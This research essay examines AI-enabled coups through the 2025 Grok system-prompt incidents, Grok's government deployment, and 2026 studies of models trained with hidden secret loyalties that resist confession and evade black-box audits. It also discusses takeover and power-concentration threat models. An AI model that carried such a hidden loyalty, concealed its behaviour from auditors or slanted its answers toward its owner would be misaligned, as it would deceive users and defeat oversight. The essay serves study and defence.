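A system prompt is ordinary text that the operator writes and software places before the user's message. The model answers based on both. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that operators commonly add such text without showing it to users. In the system prompt for Sydney, a chatbot released in 2023, Microsoft instructed the model to keep its answers short, respect the copyright in books and song lyrics, and politely decline to tell jokes that could hurt a group of people.

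An operator can change a prompt or undo the change in minutes, and the new version applies to every conversation at once. Anyone who obtains the text can see what the operator asked for, but cannot always tell what the model will do. Riedl warns that models can respond unpredictably to conflicting instructions.

In training, developers change the model itself by running it on large numbers of examples and adjusting its weights. This takes far more time and computing power than editing a system prompt, and it leaves no written statement of what the model has learned. A prompt has only limited influence over a trained model. According to Maginative, Musk complained in July 2025 that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

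### February: an order to ignore certain sources

Musk promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Within about a week of Grok 3's release in February 2025, X users noticed that its system prompt, which xAI let anyone read, had a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point" and took the episode as proof that open prompts worked.

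The employee may well have meant to help. Grok had been embarrassing its owner, Musk, by telling some users that he "spreads lies" and others that both he and Trump deserved the death penalty. But the account of who made the change and why rests on Babuschkin's word.

### May: "white genocide" in South Africa

In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had breached company policy by changing the prompt on X so that Grok would give "a specific response on a political topic".

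According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and bypassed the usual code review. xAI promised to stop employees from altering the prompt without review and to publish all of Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also blamed the change for Grok's expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews.

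xAI named nobody and never said what the new instruction was. VentureBeat points out that the Trump administration had resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States only days earlier, citing the same widely disputed claims of genocide, and that Musk had himself amplified similar rhetoric. The culprit could have been a supporter of those claims or a disgruntled employee trying to embarrass the company. It could also have been a botched experiment. Whoever it was, xAI had already said in February that one employee had changed the prompt without asking, and three months later its review process still hadn't prevented a repeat.

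### July: praise for Hitler

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. Members of Congress wrote in a letter to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). xAI switched off Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July.

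Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's fuller explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. After experiments that included ablations, which remove part of a system to see whether the behaviour stops, engineers blamed three passages. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together these led Grok to echo whatever hatred was already in a thread.

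xAI apologised, deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. The explanation is plausible, and it is compatible with Musk's complaint about the underlying model, since a model that had absorbed a lot of ugly material might need only a small push. But it also exposed a gap in the remedy from May. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. He suggested that the company publish each new prompt automatically, because doing so by hand was "clearly not adequate for the job".

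### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Days after the antisemitic replies, users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025, *Grok*) tested this by asking whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject and the remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

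Grok's system prompt, which it readily displayed, did not mention Musk, and it called for sources representing all sides on controversial questions. Answers varied. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it searched more widely and produced a long comparison of the arguments. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

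xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison also describes a second fix. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and called itself MechaHitler, so xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

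This incident is the hardest of the four to interpret. Searching for the owner's views before taking a political position looks more like loyalty to him than producing rants about South Africa does, yet nobody seems to have told Grok to do it. If Willison and xAI are right, a developer could unintentionally build a model that leans towards its owner's views simply because he is famous and the model can look them up.

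### Grok enters the government

DOGE staff were using Grok by the spring of 2025, according to press reports. A congressional letter published by Representative Beyer's office cites a press report that a DOGE employee who also worked for Musk's company SpaceX had built his colleagues an "AI assistant" based on Grok-2 and hosted it on a subdomain of his own website.

In May, Reuters reported on DOGE's use of Grok, citing three unnamed people (republished by InnovationAus as *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*). One said DOGE's team used a customised version to analyse government data and write reports. The other two said DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product. Reuters could not establish which data went into Grok, how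 the custom version worked or whether the officials complied.

Richard Painter, who had been an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Reuters that Musk might have broken a criminal conflict-of-interest law if he took part in such decisions, but not if staff promoted Grok on their own initiative to please him. Two other sources said DOGE staff had ordered that AI be trained to find messages suggesting that an employee was not "loyal" to Trump's agenda. Reuters could not establish whether Grok was involved. AI trained this way would help a leader identify the officials most likely to refuse an order, well before AI could do those officials' jobs.

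The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI, one of four worth up to $200 million each, within days of Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". On 18 July, ten House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask whether his department had independently verified that Musk could not alter the government's version of Grok on his own, and whether changes needed the department's approval.

In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how xAI had won the contract. The Office of Senator Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said xAI's selection "came out of nowhere", whereas the department had been considering other companies for months. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and who would be accountable for any failure Grok caused. She also saw no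 sign that the contract limited what Musk could do with the data.

Two weeks later the General Services Administration (GSA) made Grok 4 available to every federal agency. GSA (2025) announced a price of 42 cents per agency for 18 months, until March 2027, with xAI's engineers helping agencies install it. FedScoop connects delays in the agreement with the company's controversies. GSA argued that wide access to advanced AI makes government more efficient. It had already signed similar deals for other companies' models, so no agency had to depend on Grok.

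Hegseth announced at SpaceX that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Senators objected in a letter of 9 February 2026 because of Grok's record, which by then also included sexual deepfakes of children (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Clifford (2026) names six signatories, all Democrats. In March, Warren asked for a copy of the Pentagon's agreement with xAI and details of its safeguards against leaks of classified data (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

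### How close this came to a secret loyalty

None of these instructions to Grok could have helped anyone seize power. The February instruction came closest to a secret loyalty, because it protected two named people and most users would not have known about it. The May change promoted a cause that Musk had taken up but did not obviously help him, and the lines that xAI blamed in July favoured nobody in particular.

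The May and July changes were easy to notice because Grok's answers were so strange. The February instruction made Grok leave things out, which is harder to notice. Someone who asks Grok who spreads misinformation can't easily tell that Musk's name is missing from the list. Users caught the instruction because they could read the prompt. If the prompt had been unpublished, the same line might have lasted for months. The four known incidents are only the ones that somebody noticed, so they don't show that such changes are always discovered quickly.

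Fewer people would be in a position to notice changes to Grok inside a government. Thousands of people test the public version every day, but only DOGE staff could test DOGE's custom version, and only people with clearance can test a model on a classified network. The House Democrats therefore had good reason to ask who could alter the government's copy. According to xAI, an employee changed the public prompt without approval in February, and someone bypassed its code review in May. A chief executive could presumably make such a change more easily, by ordering it.

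Schneier and Sanders, who are critics of concentrated power, mention Grok in a September 2025 essay and argue that Musk's vision of AI in government is more about consolidating power than public benefit, but they do not mention coups. Forethought published "AI-Enabled Coups" in April 2025, so only the February incident, of the four, came early enough to influence it. It is unclear whether other writers on AI-enabled coups had Grok in mind, and the resemblance between a rogue prompt and a secret loyalty is not enough to show that they did.

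### Finding a loyalty that training put there

A loyalty trained into a model's weights leaves no written instruction for users to find. An auditor has to question the model and hope to find the circumstances in which it behaves differently. Two experiments in 2026 tested how well this works.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Many of the models at first revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

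The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had a second AI write many passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. These averages include behaviours such as flattery that show up in everyday replies, so they probably overstate how easy it is to find a loyalty that appears only in special situations. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better.

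With the best tool, the agent exposed more than 80 per cent of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared with models that had learned from sample conversations and had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. A plotter could choose the method that is harder to detect. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the easier targets and hardly at all with the rest, so having the weights would not be enough to keep a government safe. The agent also sometimes had good evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion.

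Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested Forethought's scenario more directly. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to serve one particular politician. When a user revealed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant. Many of the roughly 60,000 training conversations kept the loyalty narrow by showing the model refusing when the user had no such views or favoured a different politician.

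In tests, the loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user's views did not fit, and at most 1 per cent of conversations about another politician. On everyday requests, the altered models were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible next word, stayed below 0.006.

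They then audited the models as an outsider would, without access to the weights or the training data. They asked direct questions, supplied the first words of an answer for the model to finish, and tried three other techniques, collecting 30 answers with each. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user would trigger it. Direct questions worked only when the auditor knew the politician's name, and even then in just 10 to 17 per cent of answers.

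Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, did no better without the name. When given both the name and the trigger, it elicited the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits. But it also elicited loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits of the smallest model before anyone had tampered with it, so a suspicious auditor could easily have concluded that an untampered model was compromised.

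Davidson thought in 2025 that a million varied inputs would probably expose a secret loyalty in the systems of the time. Lamerton and Roger used far fewer, so their result does not refute him, but it suggests that a modest audit will miss a narrow loyalty unless the auditor already suspects the right person. A company or government may have only a few plausible suspects, so an auditor could try each name in turn.

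Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of the data for concerning content. It identified the planted conversations even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. But these conversations encouraged terrorism and sabotage, and examples that taught subtler favouritism would be harder to spot. The check also requires an honest person with access to the data. A chief executive plotting a coup would control the data, and a customer such as the Pentagon may receive only the finished model.

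## How far the events of 2025 explain the concern

None of the events of 2025 was an AI-enabled coup. If they made researchers worry about one, it was because of what they suggested about the future.

| Case | Who could have gained power | Nearest risk factor | What AI did | What acted as a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential power | The president | None directly, though weaker checks would help a leader who wanted singular loyalty | Almost nothing | Courts, though the Supreme Court mostly sided with the president |
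| DOGE | The president and Musk | Singular loyalty, if AI had replaced officials | Picked out contracts to cancel and did some office work | District judges, a whistleblower and auditors, mostly after DOGE had the data |
| Troops in cities | The president | Singular loyalty, if machines had replaced soldiers | No known part in the deployments | Courts, after about six months in Los Angeles |
| National AGI project | The president or the project's head | Exclusive access | Nothing, since no such project existed | Congress did not create one |
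| AI company leaders | Chief executives | Exclusive access | Nothing | Co-founders in 2017, a board in 2023 until the staff overruled it, state attorneys general in 2025 |
| Grok | Musk or an xAI employee | Secret loyalty, loosely | Gave slanted or bizarre answers | Users who read the prompt or noticed the answers |

AI played little part in any of these cases. It did least in the largest transfer of power, in which the president won control of dozens of agencies through lawsuits that people argued and judges decided. Grok did behave in ways that faintly resemble a secret loyalty, but leaving its owner's name out of an answer gives him no control over a court or an army. DOGE came closest to combining AI with state power, but it used an outdated model that misread contracts.

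The president stood to gain in four of the six cases and the head of an AI company in three. These counts overlap because Musk ran xAI while he was associated with DOGE. In a note to "AI-Enabled Coups", Forethought had imagined a similar overlap arising from the government side, where the government controlled AI so tightly that senior officials in effect became executives of an AI project.

The checks worked at very different speeds. X users found Grok's February instruction within about a week of the model's release, and OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated within five days, though neither group had legal authority. Some judges, who did have it, took more than a year to reach a final ruling. Publicity works faster than litigation, but only on things outsiders can see, and a secret loyalty is by definition hidden from them.

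A researcher following the news in 2025 would have learned more about the condition of American checks and balances than about AI. That news could still have caused the new concern, but only if the concern came after the events.

### Warnings from before 2025

The idea that AI could let a small group of people gain power over everyone else is at least a decade older than DOGE. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers this threat likelier than Hollywood's wars between machines and humanity. It suggests that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government, and that companies that know a great deal about people might face the milder temptation of using that knowledge for political marketing and social manipulation. Its evidence that people give in to such temptations is very general: some individuals already own a million times the average person's wealth,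 and some rulers already hold a monopoly on political power.

OpenAI's founders were writing to each other about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, who later co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", argued with two colleagues that AGI would make it technically possible to lock in a set of values or institutions indefinitely, by building AI systems to preserve them. Forethought's December 2024 research note on a single Western AGI project already gave concentration of power as its main reason for opposing one. Trump had won the election a month earlier, so the date doesn't entirely rule out the influence of American politics. But the danger the note described came from merging the projects, and would have existed under any president.

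The work behind "AI-Enabled Coups" probably also began before Trump returned to office. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research among other things, and Forethought thanks nearly forty people for comments. It seems unlikely that anyone could have conceived, researched and revised a fifty-page report with that many readers in the twelve weeks between the inauguration and 15 April.

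The acknowledgements include Erica De Bruin, Taeko Hiroi and Robert Kaufman, whose work on coups and backsliding the report cites. They also include Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who had asked for proof of Altman's claim about the safety panel. She is the one visible link between the disclosures about company leaders and the report, though the acknowledgements don't record what she advised.

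### What the April report took from the news

Only events before 15 April 2025 could have influenced the text. This excludes the troop deployments, the two books about OpenAI, three of the four Grok incidents and the Genesis Mission. The dismissals of inspectors general and military lawyers, DOGE's first months, Stargate and the February change to Grok all came early enough.

The authors mention only one political event of 2025, the Stargate project. They cite its plan to build 20 data centres for $500 billion as evidence that frontier AI is becoming too expensive for all but a few organisations. Serving politicians appear only in the titles of cited works: Trump in a news story about Stargate, and Xi Jinping in a 2019 article about surveillance in China.

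"AI-Enabled Coups" covers recent AI news, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. It cites a February report that OpenAI was designing its own chips, and links to a version of OpenAI's published rules for its models dated 11 April, four days before the paper came out. Its authors therefore had time to add a sentence about DOGE or the dismissed inspectors general. The lack of one suggests that the argument didn't need those events. The events may still have influenced them, since authors who want both parties to listen have good reason to leave out a sitting president.

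Their American political examples are mostly old. They cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two senior officials resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, to show that officials can refuse orders. They cite the presidents who declined to seek a third term to show that leaders sometimes accept limits voluntarily. They do mention that commentators have worried about early signs of backsliding in rich liberal democracies, but for this they cite a book from 2021.

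One of the paper's invented scenarios is much closer to the news of the time. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, demands that they put his directives first, and allows only minimal checks on whether their actions are legal. The press objects and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, let him. Many readers that April must have thought of DOGE. Schneier and Sanders had warned of nearly the same thing in February, in writing about DOGE. But the scenario could equally have come from the literature on Hungary and Venezuela, and nothing in the text shows whether DOGE inspired it.

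Forethought explains the report's focus on the United States by the country's lead in AI rather than by its politics. The post announcing the report suggested that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage an AI-enabled coup first in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI. The leading AI companies are in the United States, and if they were in another country, the report would presumably have focused more on that country.

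### The same case without a president

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Apollo Research, reached a similar scenario by starting from a question about companies, which suggests that the argument does not depend on current politics. The paper appeared in the same month as Forethought's report and concerns internal deployment, a company's own use of its most advanced systems.

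The paper starts from the fact that a company may keep its best AI for itself. As those systems improve, the company could acquire abilities that people associate with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic controls that states have. The paper then describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next system. If nobody supervises them, they could use it to consolidate power for themselves. An insider or outsider who stole the system could do the same. The person seizing power in this scenario holds no public office, and the scenario would work just as well under a president who obeyed every court order.

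*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers many problems that very rapid AI progress might cause, and treats coups as one of several ways power could become concentrated. A dictator could build completely loyal automated police and soldiers and use them to put down any uprising. A country or company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by buying up rare minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, or by filing patents on a huge scale. These arguments apply to any country or leader with a technological lead and some ambition.

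The two papers are only partly independent confirmation. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" refers readers to Davidson and his co-authors, and "AI Behind Closed Doors" uses their phrase "AI-enabled coups" in the same month they published. The field is small, and the people in it read one another's drafts. But the papers show that people could make the case, and thought it worth making, without drawing on the year's politics.

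### What Davidson and Hadshar said later

Davidson discussed current politics on AXRP in August 2025, when Daniel Filan asked him why AI-enabled coups were plausible. He began with the historical record before AI, saying that executive coups were rare but "not off the cards at all". He mentioned Hungary and Venezuela, then said many commentators thought backsliding was happening "to a very large extent in the United States as well". He did not argue for that view himself.

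He mentioned Trump's friction with the military over protests a little later, while explaining how hard it would be for a president to get soldiers to help with an executive coup. The friction was therefore an example of a check that worked, and the worry was that automation would remove that check.

Both remarks help answer an obvious objection to his argument. His best examples of executive coups come from countries whose democracies were younger or weaker than the American one, so they may not apply to the United States. The objection is weaker if an old, rich democracy is also backsliding. Without the American example, his argument still stands, but it relies more on the claim that AI could make possible something that has never happened in an old, rich democracy.

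Filan then asked how much evidence there was that AI would be useful for this kind of manoeuvring. For this part of his argument, Davidson relied on experiments rather than events in Washington. He cited research on persuasion, including an experiment that compared the votes Reddit users gave to comments by AI and by people. He had found some of these results surprising.

Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the report, gave her reasons in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 18 December 2025. She began with labour. Rulers and employers have always needed other people's cooperation, she argued, because everyone can work and nobody can take that ability away from them. If AI could do anything of economic value, most people would have nothing left to withhold. Money would also buy more power than it does now, because a billionaire with enough computers could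 make more copies of an AI system instead of having to find, persuade and organise more human workers.

She said that if she knew AI would stay at its current level forever, she "wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration", though she would worry about moderate concentration of a kind seen before in history. This is probably the clearest statement by any of the authors on whether the events of 2025 could have produced the concern by themselves, because all of those events would still have happened in her hypothetical world and she would not have been very concerned.

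The future she described for the United States also differs from the disputes of 2025, when the president fought his opponents openly in court. In her scenario there might be no fight, because hardly anyone would notice a reason for one. She expected people to keep the vote. Parties would still choose candidates, but with AI systems that favoured the technology companies supplying them. The candidates would compete to offer the best handouts to a public without jobs, and people would accept this because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believed.

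Hadshar came closest to discussing current politics when Qureshi asked whether deliberate villains were more worrying than impersonal forces. Without naming anyone, she leaned towards yes, saying that powerful people already act strategically and that she would not count on everyone suddenly becoming sensible as the danger grew.

Her written work for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, makes the same argument. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* opens by noting that the three richest men in the world own over $1 trillion between them and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. The original page of the same profile, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, says that power is nonetheless still fairly widely spread: global income inequality is falling, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company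 earns even 1 per cent. The danger it describes lies in the future, when leading projects might run millions of superintelligent systems and displace human workers. Another 80,000 Hours page, *AI-enabled power grabs*, uses a much older precedent, Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution, which helped it build an empire.

### Rival explanations

Much of the concern must then have another cause, most likely the expectation that AGI would come soon. In a note on timing, Forethought lists forecasts by the heads of AI companies. Altman had written in September 2024 that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, Amodei thought AGI possible by 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI in five to ten years. Forethought writes that many researchers and industry leaders think AI will plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, but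 itself claims only that such AI is probable enough to make its implications worth exploring. These forecasts fit the timing of the concern well, because a danger that requires superhuman AI becomes urgent only when people think such AI is near.

But early AGI would make every danger from advanced AI more urgent, including AI takeover and new biological weapons. So it can explain why researchers were alarmed in 2025, but not why some of them were alarmed about coups in particular.

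The prospect of automated AI research better explains the concern about secret loyalty and exclusive access, which both depend heavily on it. Automation would remove the engineers who might notice tampering, and it could turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates its own research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three recent years. That is about as much progress as there was between GPT-2, an early language model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, and ChatGPT. If that happened, a company four months ahead could have systems that its rivals had no means of checking.

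Automated research is also part of other arguments about AI risk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a September paper that sorts views about AI into schools, observes that people who expect AI to cause human extinction also tend to expect automated research to speed up progress dramatically. The fears of extinction and of coups grew from much the same forecast, but differ in whether the resulting systems are imagined to obey someone.

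The published argument is therefore a plausible cause itself. The 2014 warning had the robot soldiers and the tempted leaders, but the detailed account of risk factors, routes and remedies came with Forethought's report, and others quickly began to use it. "The three main doctrines" quotes the report's passage on secret loyalties at length. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, a July podcast interview with Davidson, goes through the same scenarios. *Extreme power concentration*, a map of research questions on the forum LessWrong, treats AI-enabled coups as an established example of one pathway and identifies automated labour and runaway AI research as the main causes. Having a term to cite makes it easier for people to agree that they share a concern.

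American politics had given people reason to worry before 2025. Supporters of a defeated president stormed the Capitol in January 2021, but the fullest statement of the argument about AI-enabled coups came four years later, after AI had improved enormously. The comparison is rough because the disputes of 2025 lasted longer and involved an AI executive in government, but it suggests that alarming politics were not enough to produce the concern.

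These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for some is stronger than for others. The texts that raised the concern directly support the explanations about technology. The influence of politics on readers is harder to trace, because someone who found the report convincing in June 2025, when Marines were in Los Angeles, may not know how much the deployment affected their judgment. It would be surprising if it had no effect, since people generally judge a danger more likely when they can easily picture it, and that year's news made this one easier to picture.

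Politics may also have affected which remedies seemed safe. Hadshar told Qureshi that some measures prevent one kind of coup by making another easier. Government oversight of AI companies would restrain a chief executive but could give an abusive government more power over AI. Auditing AI systems for secret loyalties would stop a company's plot, but would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly building in an off switch in case a government misused its systems. Choosing between these measures requires deciding whether to fear presidents or executives more, and the events of 2025 are relevant to that decision.

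Some later work does concentrate on governments. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* covers fields where governments have powers nobody else has, such as surveillance and law enforcement. It argues that checks in these fields are already weak and that AI could weaken them further. Companies can't easily monitor how a government uses their models, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data, and legislatures often lack access. The paper treats full coups as the extreme case and the loss of ordinary checks and balances as the near-term harm. A reader who had just watched the disputes over DOGE and the inspectors general might find this emphasis apt, but the argument doesn't depend on those disputes.

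### How likely the authors think it is

Davidson puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups at 10 per cent over the next 30 years, according to the host's summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of his July interview. The host covers all three of Davidson's threat models without specifying a country or how much each model contributes to the estimate. The estimate would be much milder if it applied to the whole world than if it applied to the United States alone.

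Davidson thought the AI of 2025 could give no significant help to a coup, so nearly all of the 10 per cent risk over 30 years must belong to later years, when much more capable systems might exist. If the risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.35 per cent a year, so the risk in 2025 would be lower than that.

An estimate like this combines at least three guesses:

chance of a coup = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance that someone well placed then tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

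Davidson has not published such a breakdown, but invented numbers show how it works. Suppose someone thinks the chance of capable enough AI within 30 years is 80 per cent, the chance of an attempt 25 per cent, and the chance of success 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives 10 per cent. If a year of American politics persuaded this person to raise the chance of an attempt to 35 per cent, the total would become 14 per cent. If the person learned instead that AI would never improve on the systems of 2025, the first number and the total would both fall almost to zero, whatever happened politically. This illustrates Hadshar's condition that political events can raise or lower the estimate only if there is some chance of the technology.

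People could reach very different answers by changing only the first guess. Forethought cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for AGI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined the term. Davidson's 30-year period ends in 2055, so someone who took the later date seriously would have to give a much lower figure than his, even if they agreed with him about everything else.

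The second guess is no firmer. "AI-Enabled Coups" states in its first footnote that it makes no claim about how many people would try to seize power in this way. It still treats the danger as serious enough to prepare for. That is a reasonable basis for taking precautions, but a poor one for putting a percentage on the risk.

People also disagree about what counts as extreme power concentration. *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post that introduced 80,000 Hours' page, notes that people have not been thinking seriously about the topic for very long. Some worry only about one person or a handful taking control, while others include outcomes in which hundreds or thousands of people rule. Some treat AI takeover as a separate danger, while others consider it a form of the same one. Two people could give very different probabilities because they are estimating the chances of different outcomes.

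These figures are judgements rather than measurements. Scholars can roughly estimate how often ordinary coups happen, and in what sort of country, by counting past ones, but no AI-enabled coup has ever happened. Waiting 30 years wouldn't test Davidson's estimate very well either, because he thinks that period will probably pass without an AI-enabled coup. He and his co-authors also believe that countermeasures could reduce the risk to a very low level, so any forecast has to include a guess about whether governments and companies will adopt them.

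## Whether talk of AI-enabled coups was seen as partisan

Most of the safeguards that Forethought recommends need the consent of people who already hold power, so Davidson and his co-authors had a practical reason to avoid seeming to attack one party. The theory would be partisan if its reasoning worked only against one side. Even if the theory is not partisan, the examples could be, because a writer who illustrates it with American news from 2025 will mostly be writing about President Trump. An audience could also take a neutral theory with neutral examples as an attack on its own side. There is fairly good evidence about the theory, mixed evidence about the examples and little evidence about how audiences took them.

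### Rules for whoever is in office

Forethought advises governments to set rules for the legitimate use of AI. Government AI "should not serve partisan interests", the armed forces should buy their AI systems from several providers, and no single person should direct enough of those systems to stage a coup. Supporters of either party could accept these rules without changing their opinion of the current president, and would probably want them most when the other party was in power.

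The rule about partisan interests can be hard to apply, because government AI has to help carry out elected leaders' policies, which are usually those of their party. Helping an agency draft a deregulation plan for a Republican president or a climate rule for a Democratic one is ordinary public work, while searching tax records for ways to embarrass the president's opponents is not. DOGE staff reportedly ordered that AI be trained to find employees who were not "loyal" to Trump's agenda. That case falls somewhere between the two, since an official could call it a search for insubordination. The rule would restrain a president only if someone he could not dismiss decided such cases.

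Forethought's main appeal to leaders draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their place in society would be. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to want strong protections, because they may not be in charge when a coup becomes possible. If they agree on protections now, they can keep one another in check later.

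A little algebra shows when this should persuade a selfish leader. Let p be the chance that the leader's own side controls the government when AI makes a coup possible, and suppose that whichever side is in control will use the opportunity. The leader gains G from absolute power and loses L if the other side gets it. Safeguards are then worth having whenever

(1 − p) × L > p × G

A leader with even odds of being in control should want safeguards if living under an enemy's dictatorship would be worse than ruling would be good, and most people would probably say it would be. But a leader who is 90 per cent sure of being in control should want them only if the loss would be more than nine times the gain. The argument for safeguards is therefore strongest years in advance, when nobody knows who will be in office, and weakest for a president who expects to use the technology himself. It is stronger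 for his supporters than for him, because a ruler with a loyal AI workforce would need supporters much less.

This reasoning applies equally to either party, but it assumes that an official's ability to refuse an order is valuable. People who hold the unitary executive theory often see such a refusal as an unelected employee overruling the voters. They can still oppose coups, since an official who refuses to help arrest legislators is hardly obstructing policy. But they would have reason to reject oversight by people the president cannot dismiss, which is among the more useful protections against a coup. The reasoning therefore fits some constitutional philosophies better than others, and in 2025 those philosophies lined up closely with the parties.

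The 80,000 Hours profile suggests that people working on the problem use less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Its main scenario takes place between 2029 and 2035 and uses invented companies, with a note that the writers had no real people or institutions in mind. The president, who is not the villain, proposes to block a merger between two AI companies, Apex and Paradox, but gives up after AI systems built on Apex's technology predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory. Over the following years, the companies' executives quietly come to dominate the council that oversees American AI.

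Invented names keep readers from arguing about whether the author is being fair to a particular politician. They also make it harder to check whether a scenario is realistic, because readers can't look up the record of an invented actor like Apex. A congressional committee deciding whether to fund auditors would want to know about real contracts and real failures, nearly all of which are tied to a particular administration.

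### Seizing power first

Soon after Forethought announced its report on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a reader described how the warning could backfire. The reader wrote that in a just world, people would prevent AI-enabled coups much as they would prevent AI takeover. In a cynical one, leaders who believed the warning would install allies to supervise AI companies, act against people they disliked, and perhaps race harder against China, all to ensure that any coup came from their own side. The reader raised this possibility without endorsing it.

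Another reader replied that this amounted to staging a coup before someone else did, and that it was a bad bet because only one person or a small, tight group can win such a contest, so almost everyone who joins it will lose. Allies can also turn on one another, the reader added, giving the relationship between effective altruists and OpenAI as an example. The first reader agreed but doubted that leaders would see this, since both Cold War superpowers had propped up dictators of uncertain loyalty.

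A third participant said that the practice was called "defensive democracy" and was normal in most of Europe. Germany's constitution, for example, lets the country's highest court ban parties that try to abolish the democratic order, but only after a case in which the accused party can defend itself. A president who puts an ally in charge of an AI company because the other party might abuse it is deciding a dispute in which he has a stake.

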